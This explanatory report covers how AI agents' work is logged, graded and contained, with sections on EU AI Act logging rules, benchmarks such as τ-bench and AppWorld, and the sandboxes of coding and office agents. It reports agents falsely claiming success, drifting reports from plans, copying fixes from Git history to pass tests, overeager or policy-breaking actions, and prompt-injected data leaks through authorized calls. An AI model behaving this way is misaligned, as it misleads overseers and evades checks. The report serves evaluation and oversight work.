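| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

Six months is a minimum. The period has to suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. The toolkit in Microsoft's specification keeps entries for 90 days by default, so a company using it for a high-risk system would normally have to extend that period. The Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator who arrives after a year might find a full description of how the logging worked but no logs.

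Article 12 lists purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but mostly doesn't specify which events to record. It is specific only about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

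None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

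Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't require logs to be tamper-evident or independent of the provider, so a provider could apparently satisfy them with an ordinary file that its own staff can change. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorized third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. This might lead some providers to protect their logs as well, but the requirement doesn't cover a provider editing its own log.

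Authorities can request access to the logs under Article 21, and companies face fines for giving the EU's AI Office incorrect or misleading information. But officials would need another record to notice that a log had been altered. Technical standards may eventually require more. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows the official European standards, but most of these are unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

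## Final state as the judge in tests and training

A tamper-evident log can preserve a false entry, so someone still has to check whether the agent did the work. People who build tests for agents usually do this by starting each run from a known state and comparing the state the agent leaves with the state the task requires. The agent's closing message counts for little or nothing. This final-state check is easier in a test than in a live business, because the tester can decide the right answer beforehand and reset everything afterwards.

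### τ-bench and its successors

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has agents act as customer service staff for an online shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a policy document and tools that read or change a database. Each task comes with a hidden list of the database changes that a correct agent would make.

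When the conversation ends, the grading program computes a hash of the agent's database. It then resets the database, makes the listed changes itself and computes a second hash. The reward is

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output),

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the two databases are identical. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain any figures the customer asked for. In one task, the customer returns a water bottle and wants to know how much two options would save, so the messages must include "54.04" and "41.64".

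An exact comparison is fair only if each task has one correct outcome. If the instructions don't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different card each time. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times and looked for this kind of ambiguity in the tasks with low success rates.

In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its chance of completing the same shop task in all eight attempts was about 25%. Scores have risen since. In the runs that Advani collected from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, eight newer model families passed 78% of airline runs, 78% of shop runs and 89% of runs in a new telecom setting.

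The current version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, came out in March 2026 and adds a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The agent has to find the relevant rules before it can freeze a card or open a dispute, for example. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), a program can grade all but one of the 97 banking tasks without a language model's judgment. At release, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks, and about 40% when given the right documents. An undated Sierra page puts the headroom at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score of about 37%.

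### One refund, three runs

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund a $54 lamp from order 1042 to the card used to buy it. The customer has a second order, 1043, on its way. Each of three runs ends with the message "I've refunded $54 to your card."

| Database row | Before | Required | Correct run | Claim only | Extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1042 | Delivered | Refunded | Refunded | Delivered | Refunded |
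| Refund for order 1042 | None | $54 to original card | $54 to original card | None | $54 to original card |
| Order 1043 | Shipped | Shipped | Shipped | Shipped | Cancelled |
| Verdict | | | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The agent that only claimed success fails on two rows. The agent that cancelled order 1043 did everything the customer asked, so a test that checked only for the refund would pass it. Comparing the whole database catches the cancellation even if the tester didn't expect an agent to change that order.

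In software engineering, the postcondition is the requested change, and the frame condition is the rule that nothing else may change. An exact comparison enforces both, but it can be too strict. An agent that made the requested change but also added a harmless note to the customer's account would fail.

### AppWorld and changes nobody asked for

AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, is more flexible. It simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Amazon, and agents write programs to operate them. *ProST* (2025) reports that each of AppWorld's 750 tasks has several hand-written tests of the final database. The tests check for unintended changes as well as the requested ones.

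Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, checked these tests by deliberately spoiling correct runs. In one task, an agent has to send Venmo payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three. Abrich repeated the last one, so a coworker received two requests for the same money, and the run still passed. The tests match each new request to a share by its recipient and confirm that old requests are intact, but they don't count the new requests.

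The audit covered 48 tasks built from 16 templates. In six tasks, from two templates, repeating the last step created a duplicate that the original tests missed. One extra test per template, which checked for the right number of new records, caught all six. The original tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out work or entered a wrong value. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the tests, so the results show gaps in the tests but don't measure how often the tests would miss agents' errors.

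Abrich found a different weakness in WorkArena, where agents fill in forms on the workplace website ServiceNow. Its grader checks the requested fields in the saved record and relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to other fields. The script stores its warning in the page, and submitting the form normally loads a new page, which erases the warning. When the grader ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. A repaired copy of the grader that stored the warning outside the page rejected all 12 such runs in a later trial.

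### False success

The claim-only run is an example of what Advani calls false success. The earlier customer service figures come from τ²-bench runs that had failed the state check. Advani sorted the closing messages of these runs by wording, and counted phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" as claims of success and phrases such as "I cannot" as honest failures. About a fifth of the failures fitted neither group clearly. Human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

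False successes made up only 6% of all runs because most runs passed. As a share of failed runs, they ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers but tended to argue that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani also examined older AppWorld runs, in which the agent marks its own task as a success or a failure in a database field, so no message has to be interpreted. Of the 1,879 marked runs that failed, agents had marked 1,425 (75.8%) as successes. That figure covers only the two agent designs that ever marked a task as a failure. The other two marked every task they finished as a success.

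Some of the τ²-bench cases counted as false successes may have been real successes. Sierra has since corrected wrong expected actions in the airline, shop and telecom tasks. If a task's answer key was wrong, an agent that did the right thing and said so would appear in Advani's count as a false success.

Advani trained a simple program to detect false successes from the words in a transcript, and it was more useful than a language model as a judge. The 10% of transcripts the program rated most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language-model judge. However, half of the program's alarms were false, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop ones, or the reverse. Because its verdict depends on style, checking the database would be better wherever possible.

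### Deciding when an agent has finished

Many harnesses let the model decide when to stop, so a wrong claim can end a run before the task is complete, as well as mislead a reader. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes an agent repairing a customer's slow internet connection. The task required at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 and declared the task done, and the harness stopped.

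The researchers asked agents on τ²-bench to end each message to the customer with a tag naming the current stage of the task. To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation so far in a fresh environment and read its state. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before they had changed anything and after they had finished, but at most 11.5% of the time in between. By contrast, after the researchers removed some extra formatting from GPT-6 Astra's replies, it was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48.1% of the time at the end, when it often described finished work as unfinished.

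In a separate experiment, a typed state store, which accepts only entries of the declared kind, determined whether the agent had succeeded. Each task had two steps, such as creating a calendar event and then sending invitations. The first step counted only if the agent filled in every required field, and the second only if it used the exact identifier from the first. Eight models each attempted all 12 tasks six times under each stopping rule, for 576 runs per rule.

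| Stopping rule | Tasks completed | Stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the stage tag is missing or says "completed" | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| No tag; a reply without a tool call returns control to the user | 53.8% | 45.5% |
| The harness reads the state and prompts the agent to continue | 40.8% | 59.0% |
| The same, but the prompt also allows default values for missing details | 81.1% | 18.6% |

Under the first rule, 22.7% of the runs ended because the agent left out the reporting tag, while only 1.6% ended because it falsely claimed completion.

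Dropping the tag raised completion by 13 points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4), but much of this came from one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which improved by 68 points. Without that model, the gain is about 5 points. The agent's instructions also differed between the groups, since only the first group had to report a stage.

The last two rows show why the state check shouldn't get too much credit. In both, the harness used the state to decide whether to stop, and a change in the prompt's wording made a 40-point difference. Checking the state prevented the harness from stopping on a false claim, but it didn't provide the details the agent was waiting for.

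Wang and colleagues rebuilt the environment three times after finding defects in its scheduling, in a check on a time field, and then in the replacement for that check. They also had it audited twice for valid actions that it rejected. Anyone who uses a state check to judge success should expect similar work.

### When the check becomes the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the program checks the final state, the model has no incentive to write a convincing summary instead of doing the work, because an agent that only claimed to refund the lamp gets no reward.

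But the check's mistakes also carry over into training. Abrich points to three training methods from 2026 (CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit) that calculate rewards from AppWorld's tests and train on a set that includes the dinner task. Each would give the run with the duplicate request the same full reward as the correct run. Training would neither encourage nor discourage the duplicate, so a model that already made duplicate requests would keep making them.

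Agents make this mistake without being prompted to. In 249 of AppWorld's 2024 baseline runs, the agent created a payment request, and in 29 of those it repeated the identical call. All 29 runs failed the task, some because a test counted the requests. Abrich didn't train a model, so it is unknown whether training would make such duplicates more common. Abrich runs a company that makes tools for checking the effects of automated actions, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

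A wrong answer key could do more damage than a missing test. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page describing a cleaned set of τ-bench airline tasks, gives examples of removed tasks, including some whose answer key included cancelling flights that the airline's policy said not to cancel. An agent that followed the policy would lose a point on such a task in a test, and training on the task would teach an agent to break the policy.

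A reward based only on state also doesn't encourage an agent to report failure honestly. An agent that can't issue a refund gets zero whether it admits this or claims success. Developers who want honest reports have to score them separately, by comparing them with the state. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) scores damage from the database before and after the run, and records the accuracy of the agent's report as a separate measure.

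### Wrong keys and forbidden routes

Faulty tasks can badly distort a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found errors in 25. Nine had expected actions that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When the researchers excluded all 25, the average chance that an agent would complete a task in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

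These averages imply that agents achieved this on only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, so half the test measured almost nothing. However, the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they would have been less likely to find tasks that were wrongly easy. Removing tasks of that kind would lower the score.

Even when the answer key is correct, an agent can break the rules and still reach the right final state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which the shop's policy forbids, and still pass. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of successful τ-bench runs, depending on the model and setting. Language models made some of those judgments, so the exact figures are uncertain. Checking rules about order or permission requires the history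 of the run. For instance, a test could require that the customer confirm in the conversation before the agent first writes to the database.

### Answers left in the environment

SWE-bench, the coding test used for the DeltaBox timings, gives an agent a project as it stood before somebody fixed a bug, then runs the project's tests to check the agent's fix. Some copies of the projects still contained later Git commits, including the one with the fix. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents found this later code through Git's logs. A copied fix passes the same tests as an original one, so the final state doesn't show whether the agent copied it.

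Cursor reports that most of the cheating it found in coding tests used either the public web or the repository's history. It now deletes the `.git` folder before the agent starts, creates a new repository with a single commit, and restores the old history only for scoring. It also blocks network access, except for downloads from approved package registries. Removing the history makes the test a little less like real work, because developers use it for legitimate reasons, such as finding out why a line is there.

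A grader can also overwrite the state it is meant to judge. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that τ-bench's grading program makes the correct changes in the live database and never restores the agent's version. This is harmless in τ-bench's own software, which doesn't check the database again after grading. But Chen's harness scored each run again after the conversation had ended, so it compared the correct final state with itself.

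Chen then replayed the recorded tool calls of all 4,320 runs on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first. A 94% success rate on a hard test might have made someone suspicious, but a smaller error of this kind could easily have gone unnoticed.

One safeguard is to test the check before trusting it. The database study planted known damage in each kind of database and required its check to detect the damage before any agent ran. Chen recommends confirming that the check fails a run that does nothing and passes the reference solution.

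### The case for reading the logs as well

Outsiders could measure the effect of the Git loophole because SWE-bench publishes the transcripts of submitted runs, as NIST points out. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should routinely do log analysis, by which they mean examining an agent's instructions, its steps and the grader's decision along with the result.

One example comes from 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on completing tasks five times out of five, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in to the customer about four times as often. A pass-or-fail score counts an undeserved refund the same as a polite failure to help, though a company would mind the refund far more. Part of the problem is the score rather than the state check, because a list of the rows that differed would also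 have revealed the refund.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that better tests would make log analysis unnecessary. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut. The Git loophole supports this, because the people who built the test hadn't thought to close it. The objection is still partly right, since the check of a single file in the module-shadowing experiment agreed with the full audit in 89 of 90 trials.

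A test, unlike a job, is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. This answers another objection, that only results matter and so an agent that finds a shortcut has shown ability. An agent that passed by copying the fix from a later version of the project can't do the same with a new bug, because the fix hasn't been written yet.

The last and strongest objection is that nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators rely on language models, which also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behavior is easier than doing the task. But Advani's judges did little better than guessing, even with the full task specification. They were asked whether the agent had completed the task, which is better checked in the database. A narrower question, such as whether the agent opened a later commit, is probably easier to answer from a transcript,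 and a person can confirm the answer by looking at one command. For broader questions, Kirgis and colleagues recommend having people label a separate sample of transcripts to measure how often the model is wrong. In their own study of the airline tasks, language models flagged suspicious transcripts, and the researchers then checked each one by hand.

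## What developers record in agent sandboxes

A company that sells an agent can't control the agent's work the way a tester can, because the files belong to its customers and nobody has written down the right answer. It has to decide in advance what the agent can reach, what to record and who can read the record. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, explains how the company made these decisions for three products and what it got wrong.

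The post describes two ways to limit the damage an agent can do. A person or another model can judge each action, or developers can use containment, which restricts what the agent is able to do, whatever it tries. Anthropic put most of its engineering effort into containment because both people and models will sometimes misjudge an action.

### A temporary container for claude.ai

Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, can write and run code, for example to turn a spreadsheet into a chart. The code runs in a container on Anthropic's servers, and a program called gVisor separates the container from the server's operating system. Each session has its own file system, which disappears when the session ends, and the code can't reach the user's computer.

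Changes inside the container are easy to undo. If the agent ruins its copy of a spreadsheet, the user still has the original. But claude.ai can also use connectors, which link it to outside accounts such as a calendar. Deleting the container does not restore a meeting the agent cancelled through a connector.

The conversation outlasts the container. The user can read it, and a company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can retrieve it for a compliance review. Anthropic's post doesn't say whether Anthropic keeps any record of file changes inside the container. If it doesn't, a file that the code created and deleted would leave no trace outside the conversation. The missing record would matter to someone investigating what the code had done, though hardly at all if the code was only making a chart.

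### Claude Code and approval fatigue

Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine because it has to work with their files and tools. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, where people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. Users approved about 93% of the requests.

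That figure doesn't prove fatigue by itself. If 93% of the requests were harmless, approving 93% could have been right. Anthropic doesn't report how many approved requests users should have refused, or how long users spent on each one. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says more cautiously that users faced with such requests "sometimes tune them out".

Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Commands can read files and write inside the project folder, but have no network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that these limits also apply to any program a command starts.

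Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, so a developer who used to see 100 a day would now see 16. Claude Code asks less often because most commands can now affect only the project folder. The figure doesn't measure accidents, and one of those commands could still delete an afternoon's uncommitted work in that folder.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, doesn't run directly on Windows, and applies only to shell commands, the text commands that an agent sends to the operating system. The agent's built-in file-editing tools run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it again outside, unless the user or an administrator has turned this option off.

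Claude Code's auto mode also reduces the number of prompts, but does so by using a second model to decide which actions are safe. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If 10 of 1,000 actions were overeager, it would stop about eight, let two through and block four harmless ones. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option, which OpenAI says changes the reviewer but gives the agent no new permissions.

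### From approving steps to supervising results

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to let the agent work and step in when it goes off course. Anthropic warns that this approach works only if the user notices the problem, which becomes harder as agents write longer commands and work in groups.

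In Plan Mode, another feature of Claude Code, the agent presents a plan, and the user edits or approves the whole plan before the agent carries out any of it. This is a better use of a person's attention than dozens of separate prompts, but a plan is not evidence of what the agent went on to do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when the work departs from the plan, the agent's report tends to drift toward the plan. A user who approved a plan and then read a matching report might therefore be reassured about sessions in which the agent did something else.

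The record matters more when people approve fewer commands in advance. If nobody reviewed a command before it ran, someone has to be able to find out afterwards what it changed and reverse it.

### Cowork and a folder without deletion

Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work, so Anthropic couldn't assume that its users would understand shell commands. It therefore put the first version in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Passwords stayed outside the virtual machine, which could access only the folder the user had selected and a `.claude` folder.

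At first, the harness ran inside the virtual machine too, so Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness out and left only the agent's code inside. The company says the move had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the code can reach.

The virtual machine and the computer share the selected folder, so the agent's changes to it remain after the session, even if the virtual machine is discarded. Cowork can connect a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The third option would have stopped the clean-up script from deleting the May invoice.

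This mode might not have stopped the script from replacing the invoice's contents with a blank page. The post doesn't say whether the mode prevents overwriting, although the mode's name suggests that it doesn't. The post also doesn't say how the mode treats renaming, which removes a file's old name. A user who needs the old contents should still keep a copy elsewhere. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends backing up important files and describes no way to roll back a connected folder.

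Cowork also asks the user before it permanently deletes a file, even in the mode that skips every other approval. This resembles the confirmation that Crane wanted for destructive requests.

Anthropic has since moved most of this work off the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions now run by default in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and the company destroys the sandbox when the session ends. Existing desktop installations can still use the virtual machine, but on individual plans, all new tasks have run in the cloud since October 6, 2026, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says users can't switch back.

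The cloud version saves the session and its files to the user's account. If the agent needs a file from a connected folder, it fetches a copy through the desktop app. It can also write to the folder, and those changes remain on the user's disk after the sandbox is gone.

### What isolation hides from a company

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It monitors which programs run, which files they change and where they connect, and it alerts the security team to anything suspicious. When these teams tried Cowork, they asked why their EDR software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs its agent in a virtual machine. This keeps the agent from reaching the rest of the computer, but it also means the EDR software can detect only one opaque program.

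The move to the cloud doesn't help, because those sessions run on computers where the company has no EDR software at all.

In May, Anthropic responded by letting administrators export Cowork's event logs. It admitted that retrieving logs afterwards "is not the same as live monitoring". *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, a later help page, calls the export a "real-time stream", so Anthropic may have improved it in the meantime. Cowork exports nothing until an administrator provides a destination address for the events.

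The events cover prompts, tool calls, errors and approvals, including whether a person approved an action or an existing permission allowed it. By default, current versions leave out most of the content. The security team might learn that the agent successfully ran a command at 10:03, but not what the command was. A company can add the text of prompts, responses and tool inputs for sessions started in the desktop app. For sessions started on the web or a phone, it gets only the basic details.

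Event numbers are also an incomplete check for missing entries in Cowork. An auditor can normally notice a missing entry from a gap in the numbers, but Anthropic explains that Cowork restarts the numbering when a session resumes after a pause. A repeated or lower number therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong, and an auditor couldn't tell from the numbers if the last few events before a pause were lost.

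Even if Cowork's event stream were complete and immediate, it would not provide the same kind of evidence as EDR software. EDR software observes what programs do, whereas Cowork's events are its own record of its tool calls and omit what happens inside a script.

Codex involves the opposite compromise. On a developer's machine, it runs commands as ordinary programs under limits set by the operating system, so EDR software can usually see them. This isolates the agent less than a virtual machine would, because its programs share the computer's operating system with everything else. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own security team uses EDR records and Codex logs together. When the EDR software reports something unusual, an AI agent reads the Codex logs for the original request, the approvals and the tool results, which help explain why the activity happened. It then passes an analysis to the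 team, which has to tell an attack from an honest mistake.

Isolating an agent doesn't have to reduce visibility this much. The agents in the module-shadowing experiment also worked in virtual machines, but the researchers controlled those machines and could add a file monitor. A company using Cowork has to rely on Anthropic to provide one.

### A transcript from the server

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes another record, a beta feature for Enterprise customers. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, so every message between the model and the harness passes through them, and Anthropic can save a transcript there without installing anything on the employee's computer. Neither the agent nor the employee can edit that copy.

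Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* states that the transcript shows what someone asked Claude to do and what Claude returned, "not what occurred on the device".

Unlike a local transcript, the server checks whether the harness has accurately reported the model's earlier replies. A harness normally sends the earlier conversation with each new request. The server compares the replies attributed to the model with the ones it captured, and marks any that it can't match as unverified. It has no such check for tool results, because those come from the user's machine. The false test results from Dai and colleagues' rigged harness would therefore have appeared in a server transcript too.

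The transcript leaves out images, the model's reasoning and the harness's standing instructions, and it shortens long tool results unless the reviewer asks for more. If the user cancels a reply, the server doesn't keep the part already shown on screen. The service also excludes some sessions, such as those that reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions that run on users' machines for six years by default, although a company can choose another period. Cowork sessions in the cloud have no default retention period, but once someone deletes a session, a reviewer can no longer retrieve it through this service. A company that needs evidence of cloud sessions should therefore export it regularly.

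### When the log shows only an authorized call

According to Anthropic's post, an agent misled by something it reads can send data where it shouldn't while using only its legitimate access. In that case, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call." In two of the incidents Anthropic learned most from, one of them an internal exercise, data left by a permitted route and the model saw nothing unusual to refuse.

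If the bookkeeper's agent had sent the invoices to the wrong client, the log would still contain a permitted action, an accepted message and no error. Only the address would be different, and the log doesn't record which address was correct.

Anthropic concludes that there is no signal to find afterwards. This conclusion is probably too strong for a company that keeps full transcripts, because the misleading text would be in the tool result that the agent read just before the call. Someone who already suspected the call could trace it to that text, much as Cordon follows links from an outgoing message to its sources. But Anthropic is right that nothing would draw attention to the call. With the default export from Cowork, an investigator wouldn't have the address.

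Anthropic checks tool results before the model reads them, even though this slows the agent down. Anthropic also limits what a misled agent could send. Passwords for connected accounts never enter Cowork's cloud sandbox, and the sandbox's temporary credentials expire within hours. All outgoing traffic has to pass through a gateway that the sandbox can't reconfigure.

### What coding tools can undo

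Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt. It keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both.

The checkpoints cover only changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* gives `sed -i`, a common command for replacing text in a file, as an example of a command whose changes are not covered. If Claude Code had run the bookkeeper's clean-up script, a rewind would not have brought back the May invoice. If the script had made the only file changes, the menu would not have included an option to restore files. Anthropic adds that a rewind usually doesn't undo edits by subagents either, and it tells users to keep using Git.

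Checkpoints in other tools can cover shell commands. GitHub's Copilot CLI takes a snapshot of the workspace whenever the user enters a prompt, but only in a Git repository. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, also takes one before commands such as `sed -i`. When the user restores a snapshot, Hermes Agent keeps the user's own edits by default, which avoids the loss that Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated.

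Codex had no undo feature ready for regular use in April 2026. OpenAI had tried one and removed it because it caused more problems than it solved, according to Vaughan's *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (2026). In August, Vaughan still found significant gaps in Codex's recovery features. OpenAI recommends Git instead. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* describes a command that lets users check the agent's work by listing all differences from the last commit, including files Git isn't tracking yet.

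Codex protects a project's Git history well. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that, in the default mode, the agent can write to the project folder but not to the `.git` folder inside it, so a command can't rewrite old commits unless the user lets it run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox protects only a few files in `.git`, so the agent can make commits by itself but could also rewrite them. Codex also recommends read-only access for any folder that isn't under version control, so that the agent can write only where the user can undo its work.

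In 2025, if the user turned checkpoints on, Google's Gemini CLI saved the whole project to a separate, hidden Git repository before a file-editing tool made a change. Shell commands did not trigger a snapshot, but each snapshot included the results of earlier commands. Cursor's editor also kept local checkpoints outside the project's Git history.

### Whether the agent can write to its own record

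Claude Code stores its transcripts as plain text in a folder in the user's home directory. Anthropic says that only the operating system's file permissions protect them. Those permissions keep other users out, but they don't block the agent's commands, which run under the user's own account. Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from writing to most of that folder, but it is off by default. Without it, a command could change a transcript if the user or a permission rule allowed the command to run.

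Codex also keeps its session files in the home directory, outside the project folder, so a command in the default sandbox can't change them. It can export its log to a company's own server, but this is off by default, and the export leaves out the text of prompts unless the company chooses to include it.

In a Cursor research project, hundreds of agents on one large machine tried to build a web browser. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the harness logged every message, system action and command output with a timestamp, so that the researchers could replay a session. The agents made about ten million tool calls in a week. The researchers used Cursor itself to search the logs and found, for example, that many agents were running `git restore` at once and interfering with each other. Lin doesn't say where the harness stored the logs or whether the agents could change them.

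Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for testing models, separates the agent from its log more cleanly. Inspect runs on the tester's machine and writes the log there, while the agent's commands can run in a container. If they do, the agent can't access the log unless the tester shares the log folder with the container. Inspect normally deletes the container after the test, so any check of the container's final state has to run before then.

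| Tool | Where it keeps the transcript | File changes by shell commands | Can the agent write to the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | User's home directory; also Anthropic's servers for many Enterprise sessions | Not in checkpoints | Local copy: possibly, if the sandbox is off. Server copy: no |
| Codex | User's home directory; optional export | No built-in undo in April 2026; Git shows the differences | Not from the default sandbox |
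| Gemini CLI (2025) | User's home directory | Only if they precede a later snapshot | Possibly, without its optional sandbox |
| Cursor's research harness | Not disclosed | Commands and their output logged | Not disclosed |
| Inspect | Tester's machine | Commands and their output logged; no general undo | No, if its tools run in a container |

For more protection, a developer can run all of Claude Code in a container, so that its file-editing tools are confined along with its shell commands. But this also puts the transcript in the container, within the agent's reach, and the transcript is lost when the container is deleted unless the developer saves it elsewhere. Sending a copy of each event to another machine as it happens would solve both problems, provided the agent has no password for that machine.

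## Work that leaves little state to check

Claude Code's checkpoints can miss a file that a script deletes, but a developer can often recover it from Git. Nothing similar exists for an agent that negotiates a price, directs work in a laboratory or advises a tenant. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best public estimate of how common such work is.

### A million tool calls, one at a time

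Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. For each call, Claude read the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point, then classified the type of work, the safeguards and whether the action could be reversed.

Nearly half the calls were for software engineering. No other field, such as customer service, sales or finance, made up more than a few percent. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, as irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer.

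The 0.8% figure may be well off, because even a low rate of labeling errors can distort the count of such a rare category. If Claude had mislabeled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 would be mistakes. If it had missed some irreversible calls, the true figure would be higher. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from reading the customers' calls.

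Claude also had to judge each call without knowing what came next, because Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions. Whether someone can undo a deletion often depends on a backup that isn't shown in the call. PocketOS's `volumeDelete` request would have looked irreversible, but Railway recovered the data. Deleting one file from a project folder looks routine, even if no other copy exists.

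Some of the actions may never have happened. Anthropic can't tell real work from tests, in which an agent might "email a customer" who doesn't exist, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls came from security evaluations.

The sampling probably matters most. Anthropic sampled calls rather than jobs, so long coding sessions count many times over. Suppose a coding agent makes 190 calls, all reversible, while two customer service agents make five calls each, the last of which sends an email. Only 1% of the 200 calls are irreversible, but two of the three jobs end with an irreversible action. The study therefore can't show how often a job has an irreversible result. It also covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.

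### What each kind of work leaves behind

The table describes a typical case for each kind of work. The overseer is the person or company responsible for the agent.

| Work | Record | Who holds it | Can the overseer read it? | What the overseer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Commits, diffs and test results | The company or its code host | Yes | Committed changes, but not what the code did when it ran |
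| Databases | Transaction log and backups | The company or its hosting provider | Usually | Changes within the recovery window |
| Office files | Old versions, if something saved them | The user's computer or a cloud storage service | Yes, if they exist | Edits and deletions, until the old versions expire |
| Email and negotiation | Messages sent and received | Each side's mail provider | Only its own side | Drafts that haven't gone out |
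| Third-party websites | Posts, accounts and server logs | The website | Public pages and its own account | Whatever the website lets it remove |
| Payments and trading | Orders, transfers and trades | A bank, card processor or exchange | Its own statements | Orders still waiting; otherwise a refund or an opposite trade, at a cost |
| Laboratory and other physical work | Commands to equipment; video or sensor readings, if any | Whoever runs the site | Only with the site's cooperation, unless it runs the site | An object's position, but not a spill or a reaction |
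| Advice and research | The answer and perhaps the sources | The agent's operator and the reader | Yes, but judging it takes expertise | Nothing that a reader has already done because of it |

For email, websites and payments, a good record usually exists, but another organization has it. Anthropic's sample included agents that traded cryptocurrency with little human direction. Anthropic had the orders but couldn't tell whether they were executed, which the exchange's records would show. An overseer needs access to such records, which it might get through an account statement, a contract or, after an incident, a formal request.

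In physical work, the record may not exist at all. Another group of calls in the sample involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. A log of those calls contains the instruction to move a container, but no organization can share where the container ended up unless a camera, a barcode scanner or a person recorded it. The overseer has to set up a way to record this before the agent starts work.

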